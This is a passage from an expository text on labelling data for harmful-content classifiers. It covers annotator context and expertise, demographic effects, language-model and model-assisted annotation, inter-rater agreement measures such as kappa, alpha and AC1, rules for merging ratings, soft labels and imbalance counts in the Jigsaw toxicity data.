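Annotators can't follow even a good rule if they lack the information it requires. In one invented example, "I'm going to kill you" looks like a threat unless the annotator can see that it answers "I told the whole office it's your birthday." In another, the other person has just mentioned suicide, but an annotator who sees only the reply, "Go on, do it", would think it looks harmless. Hiding the conversation adds a false positive in the first case and a false negative in the second. If both kinds of mistake are equally common, the class counts stay the same even though many labels are wrong.

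Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, count missing context among the causes of disagreement that dataset makers can reduce, unlike real differences of opinion. The replies to a message can also affect how offensive it seems. Sang and Stanton report that Cowan and Hodge found people judged hateful speech in public to be more offensive when the target argued back than when nobody responded, but in private they judged it more offensive when the target stayed silent. Showing annotators the rest of a thread may therefore change their opinion of a comment as well as clarify its meaning.

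Annotators should usually see what the classifier will see. If they read the whole thread but the classifier gets one message at a time, some labels will depend on messages it doesn't get, and some of its reasonable answers will count as mistakes in testing. For a guard model that reads whole conversations, annotators need the conversation and a clear instruction about which part to judge. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) showed annotators conversations of up to five turns with a chatbot and asked about the safety of the chatbot's last reply, which was highlighted. Without such an instruction, some annotators would probably mark a polite refusal as unsafe because of the abusive message before it.

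### Experts and crowdworkers

Some labels require knowledge that not all annotators have. Most people can recognise an insult, but someone who doesn't know what insulin is for may not realise that advice to stop taking it is harmful. Local slang causes similar problems. Zhang and colleagues report that some crowdworkers claim to live in the US because the pay is better, then misunderstand American terms. A short test on the relevant slang is therefore better than relying on the location in annotators' profiles.

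Expertise can also change how strictly people label. Waseem (2016) compared crowdworkers with experts, who included feminist activists. According to Zhang and colleagues, the crowdworkers were more likely to label items as hate speech, and models trained on the experts' labels performed better. Zhang and colleagues treat the additional hate speech labels as mistakes. That is reasonable if the experts' definition is what matters, but a platform's users might agree with the crowdworkers.

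In DICES, the experts were stricter than the other annotators. The dataset contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. All 123 annotators, who lived in the US and came from a balanced range of ages and ethnic groups, rated every conversation. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 annotators for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation. They counted a rating as unsafe if the annotator answered "yes" to at least one of 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. A trust and safety specialist also labelled each conversation, and five others checked the label.

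The specialists' label differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of the 350 conversations. Only the specialists chose "unsafe" on 30% of them, and only the crowd did on 4%. The specialists therefore labelled about 91 more conversations unsafe than the crowd did, a difference of 26 percentage points.

One likely reason is that these specialists write the rating guidelines and oversee safety testing, so they were probably applying a policy, while the crowd brought a range of opinions. The majority vote also hides large minorities, since a reply that 45 of the 104 annotators consider unsafe is still labelled safe. Using expert labels can therefore raise or lower the number of texts labelled harmful, depending on what the experts know and which rule they follow. Experts also sometimes disagree with each other. Sang and Stanton cite a kappa of only 0.46 between two professional moderators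 labelling comments.

### Beliefs and identity

Annotators' beliefs can affect their labels as much as their knowledge does. In the first of two studies in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had 641 US crowdworkers rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five of the posts were prejudiced against Black people but contained no swearing. The crowdworkers then answered questions about their attitudes and background.

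The table shows how these characteristics were related to ratings of the five prejudiced posts. The first four rows give correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The last two give Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average ratings divided by the spread of ratings within the groups.

| Characteristic | Rated offensive | Rated racist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
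| Belief that hate speech is harmful | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Support for unrestricted offensive speech | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| Women compared with men | d = 0.32 | d = 0.34 |
| Black compared with white annotators | d = 0.30 | not significant |

A d of 0.32 between two groups of equal size equals a correlation of about 0.16, so beliefs and politics mattered much more than gender. The difference by race was also small in absolute terms. Black annotators gave an average offensiveness rating of 3.85 out of 5, and white annotators gave 3.59. All these figures use each person's average over five posts, which evens out some of the randomness in single ratings, so the relationship with a label for one text would be weaker.

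Conservative annotators rated posts with ordinary swearing as more offensive than liberals did (a correlation of 0.17), and in the second study they gave higher ratings to posts in African American English. They were therefore not more lenient on every kind of post. Kennedy and colleagues' Rasch model can't capture this, because it gives each annotator a single level of strictness. Replacing one group of annotators with another could shrink the bias class and enlarge the toxicity class of the same dataset.

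The second study was closer to ordinary labelling work, with 173 annotators, 571 posts and six ratings for each post. Annotators' racist beliefs again predicted lower ratings for prejudiced posts, and the belief that hate speech is harmful predicted higher ones. But the significant results for those posts don't include annotators' politics, gender or race. This time, the statistical model accounted for each annotator's general tendency to give high or low ratings.

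### Groups and individuals

That change in method is central to a wider dispute. Some researchers argue that earlier analyses exaggerated demographic differences, and that these are small compared with differences between individuals. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) provide some of the strongest evidence for this in *Who and What?*, which re-analyses several datasets, including POPQUORN, a set of 1,500 Reddit comments that 262 people rated for offensiveness.

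Each of these people gave about 50 ratings. Suppose ten of the annotators are over 60 and, by chance, most of them are strict. An analysis that treats every rating as independent would count their 500 ratings as 500 separate pieces of evidence about whether older people are strict, although they come from only ten people. Maurer and colleagues avoided this by giving each annotator a personal baseline. With these baselines, no characteristic, including age, gender, ethnicity and politics, had a clear overall effect in POPQUORN or in Kennedy and colleagues' Measuring Hate Speech. Pei and Jurgens, who created POPQUORN, had found differences between groups in an analysis without personal baselines.

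This doesn't prove that the differences are zero, because Maurer and colleagues' method is designed to push small and uncertain effects towards zero, and 262 people is a small sample for estimating the effects of several characteristics at once. Some effects also appeared only for certain texts. In POPQUORN, hateful words influenced older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings. Across four datasets, the researchers conclude that annotators' attitudes strongly affect their ratings, but that the patterns vary considerably between datasets.

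Other studies did find differences between groups of annotators. Aroyo and colleagues cite a study by Goyal and colleagues in which annotators who were African American or LGBTQ rated toxicity significantly differently from those who were neither. Zhang and colleagues describe a study by Salminen and colleagues in which crowdworkers from 50 countries scored the same comments, and nationality significantly affected how hateful they found the comments. Differences between countries may well be larger than those between groups within the US.

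Even a small difference between groups can change a dataset, although it is a poor guide to any one person's ratings. In Sap and colleagues' first study, the difference between Black and white annotators was a d of 0.30. If ratings follow a bell curve, a Black annotator would give a higher rating than a white annotator only 58% of the time. But if half of the white annotators put a borderline post above the cut-off for "toxic", 62% of the Black annotators would. With a majority vote among three people, the chance of a toxic label would be 50% with white annotators and 67% with Black ones. The choice of annotators would hardly affect the labels on clear-cut posts.

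Choosing annotators by demographics is a crude way to get a range of opinions. Sap and colleagues suggest asking annotators directly about relevant attitudes, and in their second study they shortened each attitude scale to one question. A demographically mixed group is still a sensible precaution for borderline texts, especially if the dataset's makers keep each annotator's ratings.

### Language models as annotators

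A language model can label 20,000 texts in a day without the cost of recruiting people, but researchers still need to compare its labels with human ones. The main risk for class counts is that the model makes the same mistake every time.

de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, in *RTP-LX*, tested this in 28 languages, with about 1,100 toxic prompts in each. Translators adapted 1,000 English prompts to local culture. For most languages, native speakers also wrote 50 to 100 prompts that could lead to offensive replies for local reasons but contained no openly toxic words. In Thailand, where criticism of the monarchy can have legal consequences, even a question about a monarch's role might lead to such a reply. Three professional annotators per language rated toxicity from 1 to 5 and seven other harms, such as bias, insults and violence, from 1 to 3.

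Human annotators had an average weighted kappa of 0.62, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Of the ten language models tested, GPT-4 Turbo agreed most with the human majority, at about 0.4. The models did well on insults, violence and sexual content, but poorly on bias, attacks on identity and microaggressions, which include flattering stereotypes. Agreement also fell by up to about 10% in languages with less text online.

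The models also tended to use only the lowest and highest levels of the three-point scales, skipping the middle one, which was meant for harm that depends on context. A model that labels this way could leave a dataset with almost no texts labelled "mild", even if the collection contained many. Someone who noticed the shortage might blame the sampling rather than the annotator and go looking for more mild texts.

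The tests date from May 2024, and newer models may have overcome these problems. On the 3,000 tweets, however, Reiter and colleagues found only a modest difference between generations. GPT-5.4's average kappa with the human majority was 0.59, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o-mini. A majority vote of three crowdworkers is unreliable on such tweets, which limits how well any model can match it. It is useful to have people label a sample from each language and compare the counts at every level, because overall agreement can be good even when a level is missing.

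### Reviewing labels that a model has filled in

Many projects try to combine the speed of a model with human judgement by having people correct the model's labels. Raza, Rahman and Zhang (2024), in *BEADS*, did this for 50,000 texts from social media and the news, with labels for bias, toxicity and sentiment among others. Raza also led the work on CMD, but for BEADS, GPT-4 labelled every text first, after seeing two or three examples of each task. Twelve experts then reviewed the labels in three stages:

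1. They checked GPT-4's labels against the guidelines.
2. They discussed ambiguous or flagged texts until they reached a consensus.
3. They re-labelled texts where GPT-4's answer differed from the human interpretation.

This order of work risks *anchoring*, which means relying too heavily on the first answer one sees. A reviewer who would have marked a polite stereotype as biased may accept "not biased" if that label is already on the screen. Kern and colleagues warn of this risk and cite research on confirmation bias in listing homes for surveys. A heavy workload adds to the pressure to accept the existing label, because accepting it is quicker than changing it. Even with only one reviewer per text, each expert in BEADS would have had about 4,200 texts to check, or 70 hours of work at a minute per text.

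Anchoring probably does the most damage to labels for rare and subtle classes. If the model misses a stereotype, it pre-fills the label "not biased", and nothing on the screen prompts the reviewer to look again. Reviewers may also agree because they accepted the same suggestion, so high agreement would not show that the labels are right. The paper on BEADS gives neither an agreement score nor the share of GPT-4's labels that the experts changed, which makes it hard to judge how much the review improved the labels.

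Dataset makers can measure anchoring with a small experiment. For example, they could take 200 texts that experts have labelled without help and give each one a wrong pre-filled label. One group of new reviewers would check these texts, mixed in with correctly labelled ones, while a second group would label the same 200 from scratch.

| Group | Wrong labels after the work | Share of the 200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
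| Saw the wrong label first | 60 | 30% |
| Labelled from scratch | 20 | 10% |

The 20-percentage-point difference is the effect of anchoring. If the model had mislabelled 5,000 of 50,000 texts, about 1,500 would still be wrong after the review, compared with 500 if people had labelled those texts from scratch. The planted mistakes should resemble the model's real ones, because reviewers will easily catch a death threat labelled "harmless", and a test full of such cases would make the review look more effective than it is.

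A simple remedy is to hide the model's label until the reviewer has chosen one, then send any disagreements to a second person. This takes longer than checking pre-filled labels, so a project with little money could reserve it for the test set, where wrong labels distort the scores.

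## Measuring agreement and merging ratings into one label

When several annotators have rated the same texts, a dataset's makers usually measure how well the annotators agree, then merge the ratings into one gold label per text. Both steps are harder when harmful texts are rare. Two annotators can agree on 95% of texts and still disagree about most of the texts that either considers harmful. The choice of merging rule can also change the size of a rare class by a factor of twenty.

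### Correcting for chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of texts to which two annotators give the same label. It can be misleading, because two people who each mark a random 5% of texts as harmful will agree on about 90% of them, mostly by both answering "safe". Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the raw agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected if the annotators assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A negative kappa means the annotators agreed less often than expected by chance.

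*Cohen's kappa* compares two annotators and calculates Pₑ from how often each one uses each label. *Fleiss' kappa* allows more than two. For each text, it takes the share of pairs of annotators who agree, so if two of three people flag a text, one pair in three agrees. It averages these shares across texts and calculates Pₑ from the pooled label rates of all annotators. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) explains that Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of ratings for every text.

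*Krippendorff's alpha* is calculated from disagreement instead of agreement, as 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle missing ratings and count some disagreements as worse than others. For two annotators who choose between unordered labels, alpha is only approximately equal to Cohen's kappa, although James describes them as equivalent. They differ because alpha pools the rates at which the two annotators use each label. If one annotator flags 10 of 100 texts and another flags the same 10 plus 20 more, Cohen's kappa is 0.41 and alpha is 0.38.

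### Near misses on ordered levels

Plain kappa treats a disagreement between low and medium harm as no better than one between low and high. In this invented example, annotators A and B rate the harm of 100 texts:

| | B: low | B: medium | B: high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: low | 60 | 8 | 2 |
| A: medium | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| A: high | 2 | 2 | 6 |

They agree on 76 texts, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.48. *Weighted kappa* gives partial credit for near misses. With linear weights, a one-level disagreement counts half as much as a two-level one, and kappa rises to 0.53. With quadratic weights, a one-level disagreement counts a quarter as much, and kappa is 0.59. Both sets of weights assume that the levels are equally far apart.

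Alpha's ordinal distance avoids that assumption by basing the distance between two levels on how many ratings they and the levels between them received. It adds half the ratings at each of the two levels to all the ratings in between, and alpha squares the result. The 200 ratings in the example are 140 low, 40 medium and 20 high, so the distance is 70 + 20 = 90 from low to medium and 20 + 10 = 30 from medium to high. After squaring, a disagreement between low and medium counts nine times as much as one between medium and high. Alpha is 0.56 here, but it would hardly change if the annotators confused a few more medium and high texts. That distinction may matter most in a safety dataset, so it is worth publishing the full table as well.

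The choice of agreement measure can change how reliable a dataset's labels appear. Three annotators rated severity levels for the test set of *BingoGuard* (2025), a guard model that predicts how harmful a text is. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.53, but ordinal alpha for the same ratings was 0.67, which suggests that many of the disagreements were between nearby severity levels.

### The prevalence effect

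Suppose two annotators label two collections of 1,000 texts each and agree on 95% of the texts in both. Each annotator marks half of the texts as harmful in the first collection and 5% in the second.

| | Half harmful | 5% harmful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both say harmful | 475 | 25 |
| Only one says harmful | 50 | 50 |
| Both say safe | 475 | 925 |
| Raw agreement | 95% | 95% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 90.5% |
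| Cohen's kappa | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Agreement on harmful texts | 95% | 50% |
| Agreement on safe texts | 95% | 97% |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

In the second collection, kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.47. Agreement on harmful texts is the chance that one annotator marks a text as harmful when the other does. Each annotator marked 50 texts as harmful in the second collection, and they agreed on 25 of them, so agreement on harmful texts is 50%.

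Some statisticians call this drop the kappa paradox and consider it a flaw. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media posts about harm from AI, two annotators checked the output of an automated pipeline and judged most of it correct. They agreed on most items, but kappa fell to 0.000 on some tasks because one annotator gave the same answer every time. When that happens, the raw agreement equals the agreement expected by chance, which makes kappa zero. For example, if one person marks all 100 items as correct and another marks 95, both figures are 95%.

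Kappa can even be negative when annotators usually agree. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, two annotators gave a summary's form the same rating 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, but weighted kappa was −0.11. Just 14 summaries could produce these figures. If one annotator gave the top rating to 13 summaries and the other gave it to 12, and no summary was rated lower by both, they would agree on 11 of the 14, slightly less than expected by chance.

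Gwet's AC1 is the most common alternative. It uses kappa's formula with a different Pₑ, which for a yes/no label is 2p(1 − p), where p is the pooled share of "yes" answers. When p is 5%, Pₑ is only 9.5%, so AC1 stays close to raw agreement. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* plots both measures and shows that the paradox becomes noticeable once prevalence passes 60%, while AC1 is much less affected.

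However, AC1 can make poor labels look good. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) simulated annotators who gave each label at random with a probability of 20%. A version of kappa was about 0, as it should be for random labels, but AC1 averaged 0.53. For random labels given with a probability of 5%, the AC1 formula gives 0.90.

Kappa is a poor measure of annotators' skill, as its critics say, because it also depends on how common harmful texts are. Suppose each annotator mislabels a random 10% of texts. Using Menzner and Leidner's formulas, kappa is 0.64 if half of the texts are harmful, 0.53 if 20% are, and 0.25 if 5% are. The lower kappa in the last case does reflect worse labels, though. Of 1,000 texts, an annotator would correctly flag 45 of the 50 harmful ones and wrongly flag 95 safe ones, so only about a third of the "harmful" labels would be right.

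A low kappa on a dataset with rare harms is therefore a useful warning rather than a flaw. It doesn't show that the annotators were careless. Kappa is a bad way to compare datasets with different prevalence, and it is less precise when the label is rare. In the table above, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.87 to 0.93 for the balanced collection and 0.35 to 0.60 for the imbalanced one.

### What to report

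Agreement on harmful texts is the easiest of these figures to interpret, and readers can calculate all the others from the full table of ratings. Kappa, raw agreement, prevalence and agreement on the rare class are a good minimum if there is room for only a few numbers. Researchers can add AC1 as a second measure, but Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main measure before seeing the results, to avoid the temptation to report whichever looks best.

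People often translate agreement scores into words, which makes it tempting to choose whichever measure gives the higher score. On the best-known scale, by Landis and Koch, a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* reports that Landis and Koch acknowledged these bands were arbitrary. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, which Gwet co-wrote, one pair of clinicians diagnosing a personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. Switching from kappa to AC1 would move their agreement from "moderate" to "substantial", even though the diagnoses would be the same.

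Schemas with many labels need a separate agreement score for each label. Menzner and Leidner give an example in which three annotators looked for 31 types of bias in four news sentences. None of the annotators used 20 of the types, and this counted as agreement that those types were absent. Removing those 20 labels lowers raw agreement from 91% to 76% and AC1 from 0.90 to 0.65, but leaves Menzner and Leidner's version of kappa at 0.23.

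Annotators could disagree completely about a rare label, such as threats, without much effect on an overall kappa. Menzner and Leidner show that the overall kappa is a weighted average of the scores for the separate labels, with weights of 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of texts given the label. A label on half of the texts gets a weight of 0.5, and a label on 1% gets about 0.02.

### CMD's agreement scores

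Raza and colleagues report Fleiss' kappa for CMD in two places, and the figures don't match. The main text gives a range of 0.62 to 0.74 across the categories, with an average of 0.69. The appendix gives these scores:

| Axis | Fleiss' kappa |
| --- | --- |
| Bias | 0.78 |
| Toxicity | 0.75 |
| Harm | 0.72 |
| Negative sentiment | 0.70 |
| Overall | 0.69 |

The scores for bias and toxicity are above the top of the range in the main text, and no axis is close to the bottom. The overall score is lower than all four axis scores, so it can't be their average, weighted or not (the unweighted average is 0.74). It could be the score for the separate unsafe/benign label, the score for complete sets of answers, or a mistake.

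All of these figures are well above zero, which suggests that the annotators agreed much more often than they would have by chance. They may have agreed least about sentiment, which the guidelines defined poorly and which the annotators of the Punjabi songs also disagreed about.

The scores are much less informative about the rare levels. Only 9.6% of the texts have high harm. If the annotators' ratings had the same distribution as the final labels, chance agreement on harm would be 55%, and the published kappa of 0.72 would mean that about 87% of pairs of ratings matched. A second annotator could then have confirmed anywhere from 34% of the high ratings, if every mismatch involved one, to all of them, if none did. Both extremes are unlikely, but kappa alone can't rule them out.

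Before relying on the scores, a reader should find out how many people rated each text, whether students worked independently of the experts who mentored them, and whether the calculation used every level. For example, the row for "negative sentiment" may compare negative with everything else, which would hide disagreements between neutral and positive.

### Rules for merging ratings

The table shows what different merging rules do if five annotators rate a comment's toxicity as none, none, mild, mild and high.

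| Rule | How it works | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority | More than half of the annotators must choose the same level | no label |
| Any vote | The most severe rating wins | high |
| Unanimity | A comment counts as toxic only if everyone rates it above none | none |
| Median | The middle rating wins | mild |
| Expert decision | A specialist chooses, often only when annotators disagree | depends on the expert |
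| Soft label | The dataset keeps the share of ratings at each level | 40% none, 40% mild, 20% high |

The label also depends on whether the makers combine levels before or after counting votes. No level has a majority here, but three of the five annotators consider the comment toxic to some degree, so combining "mild" and "high" first would make the majority label "toxic".

Three annotators always produce a majority on a yes/no question such as CMD's bias axis. On an axis with three answers, they can each choose a different one, so the experts who settled CMD's disputes probably decided more of the labels for toxicity, sentiment and harm than for bias.

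The rule can determine the size of the harmful class. Suppose each of three annotators independently flags a text as harmful with a probability of 0.3:

- Under "any vote", the text is harmful unless all three pass it, so the probability is 1 − 0.7³ = 0.66.
- Under majority, two or three must flag it, so the probability is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.22.
- Under unanimity, all three must flag it, so the probability is 0.3³ = 0.03.

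In a dataset of 20,000 such texts, the harmful class would contain about 13,100, 4,300 or 540 texts, depending on the rule. Safe texts would be the minority under "any vote" but would outnumber harmful ones by 36 to 1 under unanimity.

This is an extreme case, because every text is equally borderline and the annotators agree no more often than chance. In a more realistic collection, each annotator might have a 0.9 probability of flagging any given text in one quarter of the collection and a 0.1 probability for any text in the rest. They would still flag 30% of texts on average, but Fleiss' kappa would be 0.57 instead of 0.

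| Rule | Harmful if all texts are borderline | Harmful if most texts are clear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any vote | 66% | 45% |
| Majority | 22% | 26% |
| Unanimity | 3% | 18% |

The rule for merging ratings matters less when annotators agree more. But even with a kappa close to *BingoGuard*'s, labelling a text harmful if any annotator does gives two and a half times as many harmful texts as requiring all annotators to agree that it is.

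Adding annotators also makes the harmful class larger under "any vote" and smaller under unanimity. In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*, the five researchers re-labelled 100 posts from HateXplain, a hate speech dataset. Two of them agreed on 81% of the posts, but all five agreed on only 56%. Both rules are therefore unsuitable for most datasets in which the number of ratings per text varies. In the Civil Comments data, for example, most comments have ten ratings or fewer, but *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* found over a thousand comments with more than 1,000 ratings each. Almost all of those would probably count as toxic under "any vote".

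### What a majority vote leaves out

A majority vote can also remove texts from a dataset. EXIST, a series of public competitions on detecting sexism, used memes in one of its 2026 tasks. *BioSentinel at EXIST 2026* (Munisamy, Raguveer and Kuila, 2026), a paper by a competing team, reports that six annotators labelled each meme as not sexist, directly sexist or "judgemental", which the team describes as implicit or ironic sexism. A meme received a single label only if one class had more than two votes.

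| Label | Memes | Share of all 3,984 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not sexist | 1,801 | 45% |
| Direct | 902 | 23% |
| Judgemental | 446 | 11% |
| No single label | 835 | 21% |

The organisers left the 835 unresolved memes out of the single-label scoring. Most of these were probably 3–3 ties, since six votes can otherwise fail to produce a winner only by splitting 2–2–2. There are almost twice as many unresolved memes as judgemental ones, the rarest class, so a different way of breaking ties could have changed the size of that class considerably. Leaving out the unresolved memes also makes the test easier, because models are scored only on memes that people found clearer.

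Majority voting also gives some annotators more influence than others. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* found that one person had rated 28% of the texts in HateXplain. In the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), a collection of posts labelled for offensiveness, 80% of the ratings came from white annotators. Black annotators disagreed with the final label more often (17.4%) than white annotators did (12.2%). A majority vote tends to overrule a small group whose ratings differ from those of other annotators.

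The same researchers tried replacing the single label with three. They took 100 texts each from HateXplain, SBIC and Civil Comments, and asked whether each text was offensive because of its words alone (strict), offensive in a broader sense (relaxed), or offensive even if its author belonged to the group it was about (in-group). Of the 100 SBIC texts, 60 were originally labelled offensive. Under the new majority labels, 40 were offensive by the strict definition, 51 by the relaxed one and 46 by the in-group one. The strict labels matched the original ones for 54 texts, and the relaxed labels matched for 86.

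The finding that extra labels don't guarantee better agreement rests on uneven comparisons. On HateXplain, all the annotators agreed on 62% of texts originally and on 58% to 61% with the new questions. But each text had three annotators originally and five with the new questions. Five people are less likely to be unanimous than three, so agreement between pairs of annotators may have improved. On SBIC, unanimity fell from 75% to between 64% and 67%, but some of the original texts had only one annotator and so were automatically unanimous.

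The researchers also labelled the SBIC texts a second time, at least a week later. Those using a single label gave the same answer 91% of the time on average, and those using three labels 86% to 89% of the time. The difference between the methods means little because the test covered only five people and 100 texts. But if people change about one answer in ten when they reread a text, a dataset's makers shouldn't treat every disagreement between two people as a difference of opinion.

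### Estimating who is reliable

A majority vote counts a careful annotator and a careless one equally. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that weights annotators by their estimated error rates. For a yes/no label, it works as follows:

1. Start with provisional labels, usually from a majority vote.
2. Use these to estimate the prevalence of harmful texts, the share of them that each annotator catches, and the share of safe texts that each one wrongly flags.
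3. Use the estimates to calculate the probability that each text is harmful.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities, until they stop changing.

Suppose the method estimates that 10% of texts are harmful. Annotator A catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of safe texts. Annotators B and C each catch 60% and wrongly flag 10%. If only A flags a text, the odds that it is harmful are:

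(0.1 / 0.9) × (0.9 / 0.01) × (0.4 / 0.9) × (0.4 / 0.9) ≈ 2

The first fraction comes from the prevalence, and the others come from A flagging the text and B and C not flagging it. Odds of about 2 to 1 are a probability of 66%, so the text is probably harmful, although the majority didn't flag it. If B and C flag a text and A doesn't, the same calculation gives a probability of 29%, so the text is probably not harmful, even though the majority flagged it.

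These probabilities depend strongly on prevalence. If only 1% of texts were harmful, the probability that the text flagged only by A is harmful would fall from 66% to 15%, and a developer using a 50% cut-off would then label it safe. The error rates are also hard to estimate for rare harms, because an annotator who rates 200 texts, 5% of them harmful, sees only ten harmful ones.

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that every text has one correct answer and that annotators make mistakes independently. If most annotators miss the same coded insult, the one who recognises it will look unreliable, and their labels will be given less weight. Like the Rasch model, the method is useful for correcting differences in how people apply a standard, but it can't determine which standard is right.

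### Keeping the disagreement

A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each category. If four of six annotators call a meme directly sexist, one calls it judgemental and one calls it not sexist, its soft label is 67%, 17% and 17%. All 835 unresolved memes in EXIST can have soft labels, and the organisers scored the systems' predicted distributions as well as their single answers.

Munisamy and colleagues trained a small language model on the text of the memes, using single labels, soft labels or both. The table shows how well it predicted the distribution of votes (higher is better) and its average F1 over the three classes.

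| Training labels | Score for predicting votes | Average F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single | 0.142 | 0.348 |
| Soft | 0.312 | 0.294 |
| Both | 0.315 | 0.354 |

Training on soft labels made the model much better at predicting annotators' votes but slightly worse at predicting the single label. The single-label training also gave extra weight to the rare judgemental class, which may explain part of the drop in F1. The results come from one set of 598 memes, so small differences could be due to chance. Even when trained on both kinds of label, the model detected judgemental memes poorly, with an F1 of 0.07, probably in part because it couldn't see the images.

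Soft labels record how many people objected, but not who. Multi-annotator models keep track of who objected by learning to predict each person's ratings separately, usually with most of the model shared across annotators. *Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification* (Xu, Theune and Braun) compared soft labels with two methods that train separate models on different annotators' ratings and combine their predictions. One method used BERT, and the other the larger Llama 2 with written instructions. The paper scored each method by cross-entropy, which is lower when the predicted distribution is closer to the annotators' ratings.

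| Method | Hate speech in tweets | Abuse of chatbots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT trained on soft labels | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Separate BERT models | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| Separate Llama 2 models | 1.24 | 0.62 |

The reversal is probably because the chatbot dataset identifies its eight annotators. The tweet dataset doesn't show which five of its 20 annotators rated each tweet, so a separate model can't learn any one person's standard. The datasets also differ in size and number of levels, which may explain some of the gap. Anyone building a dataset can keep both options available by storing an anonymous ID with each rating.

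Xu and colleagues also showed people predictions from models trained on soft labels and on majority labels. Participants generally considered the soft-label predictions more reasonable, but they saw only ten texts from each dataset.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) extends this idea by letting a website choose whose opinions count. Its model predicts how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. The website specifies a jury, for example one in which half of the members are women, and the system selects annotators who fit and combines their predicted ratings. Juries chosen by people with moderation experience gave different results from an ordinary classifier for 14% of comments. This method makes the choice of whose opinions count explicit, but the juries are simulated, and the system may predict a group's opinions badly if the dataset includes few annotators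 from that group.

The 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition tested both approaches by having teams predict the distribution of ratings for each text and the ratings of individual annotators. The system described in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) won both tasks overall. It prompted a language model with examples of each annotator's earlier ratings to predict new ones, and these examples were crucial to its performance. This is good evidence that annotators have consistent habits that a model can learn. However, the four datasets covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and logical inference, so the result may not apply to toxicity or harm.

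### When a single label is better

Some uses require a single label. A platform must either remove a post or leave it up, and it should treat two people who post the same threat alike. If its policy bans threats, the label should record whether the post breaks that rule, not how many annotators dislike it. A soft label of 67% could mean that the rule is unclear, that people hold different values, or that one annotator misread the post. Zhang and colleagues point out that these kinds of disagreement are hard to separate, and a model trained on soft labels learns all of them.

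Soft labels based on three people are also imprecise. If 30% of all possible annotators would flag a text, there is a 34% chance that none of the three will, which makes its soft label 0%. With ten annotators, the chance falls to 3%, but paying ten people to read every text is expensive when most texts are harmless.

For enforcing a policy, the money is usually better spent on settling disputes. In the earlier example with 5% prevalence, the two annotators disagreed about 50 of 1,000 texts. An expert could review those 50 fairly quickly, though they make up two-thirds of the texts that either annotator flagged. The expert should write down the reason for each decision so that the guidelines can cover similar cases. This process won't find harmful texts that both annotators missed, so the expert should also check a random sample of the texts they both passed.

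Even then, the dataset's makers should publish the individual ratings alongside the final labels, so that someone with a stricter or more lenient policy can apply a different merging rule.

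## Counting the imbalance and splitting the data

Once every text has its final labels, the dataset's makers can count the texts in each class and split them into training and test sets. It makes sense to do both together, because a class that looks large enough in the whole dataset may have only a handful of texts in the test set.

### Labels per text and imbalance ratios

If every text has exactly one label, the class counts describe the imbalance completely. If texts can have several labels or none, a few more numbers are useful. Charte, Rivera and colleagues (2018), in *Tips, guidelines and tools for managing multi-label datasets*, give formulas for the usual ones:

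- cardinality = total number of labels on all texts / number of texts
- imbalance ratio of a label = count of the most common label / count of that label
- mean imbalance ratio = sum of the labels' imbalance ratios / number of labels

The training file from Jigsaw's Wikipedia competition has 159,571 comments. *Hate, Obscenity, and Insults* (Alshamrani, Abusnaina and colleagues, 2021) lists the counts for every label except "severe toxic", which applies to 1,595 comments.

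| Label | Comments | Share | Imbalance ratio | Comments without the label for each one with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic | 15,294 | 9.6% | 1 | 9 |
| Obscene | 8,449 | 5.3% | 1.8 | 18 |
| Insult | 7,877 | 4.9% | 1.9 | 19 |
| Severe toxic | 1,595 | 1.0% | 9.6 | 99 |
| Identity hate | 1,405 | 0.9% | 10.9 | 113 |
| Threat | 478 | 0.3% | 32.0 | 333 |

These counts add up to 35,098 labels, so the cardinality is 35,098 / 159,571 = 0.22. This average is unrepresentative because about 143,300 comments have no label and the others have 2.2 on average. The mean imbalance ratio is 9.5 but would be 5.0 without the threat label, so the separate ratios are more informative.

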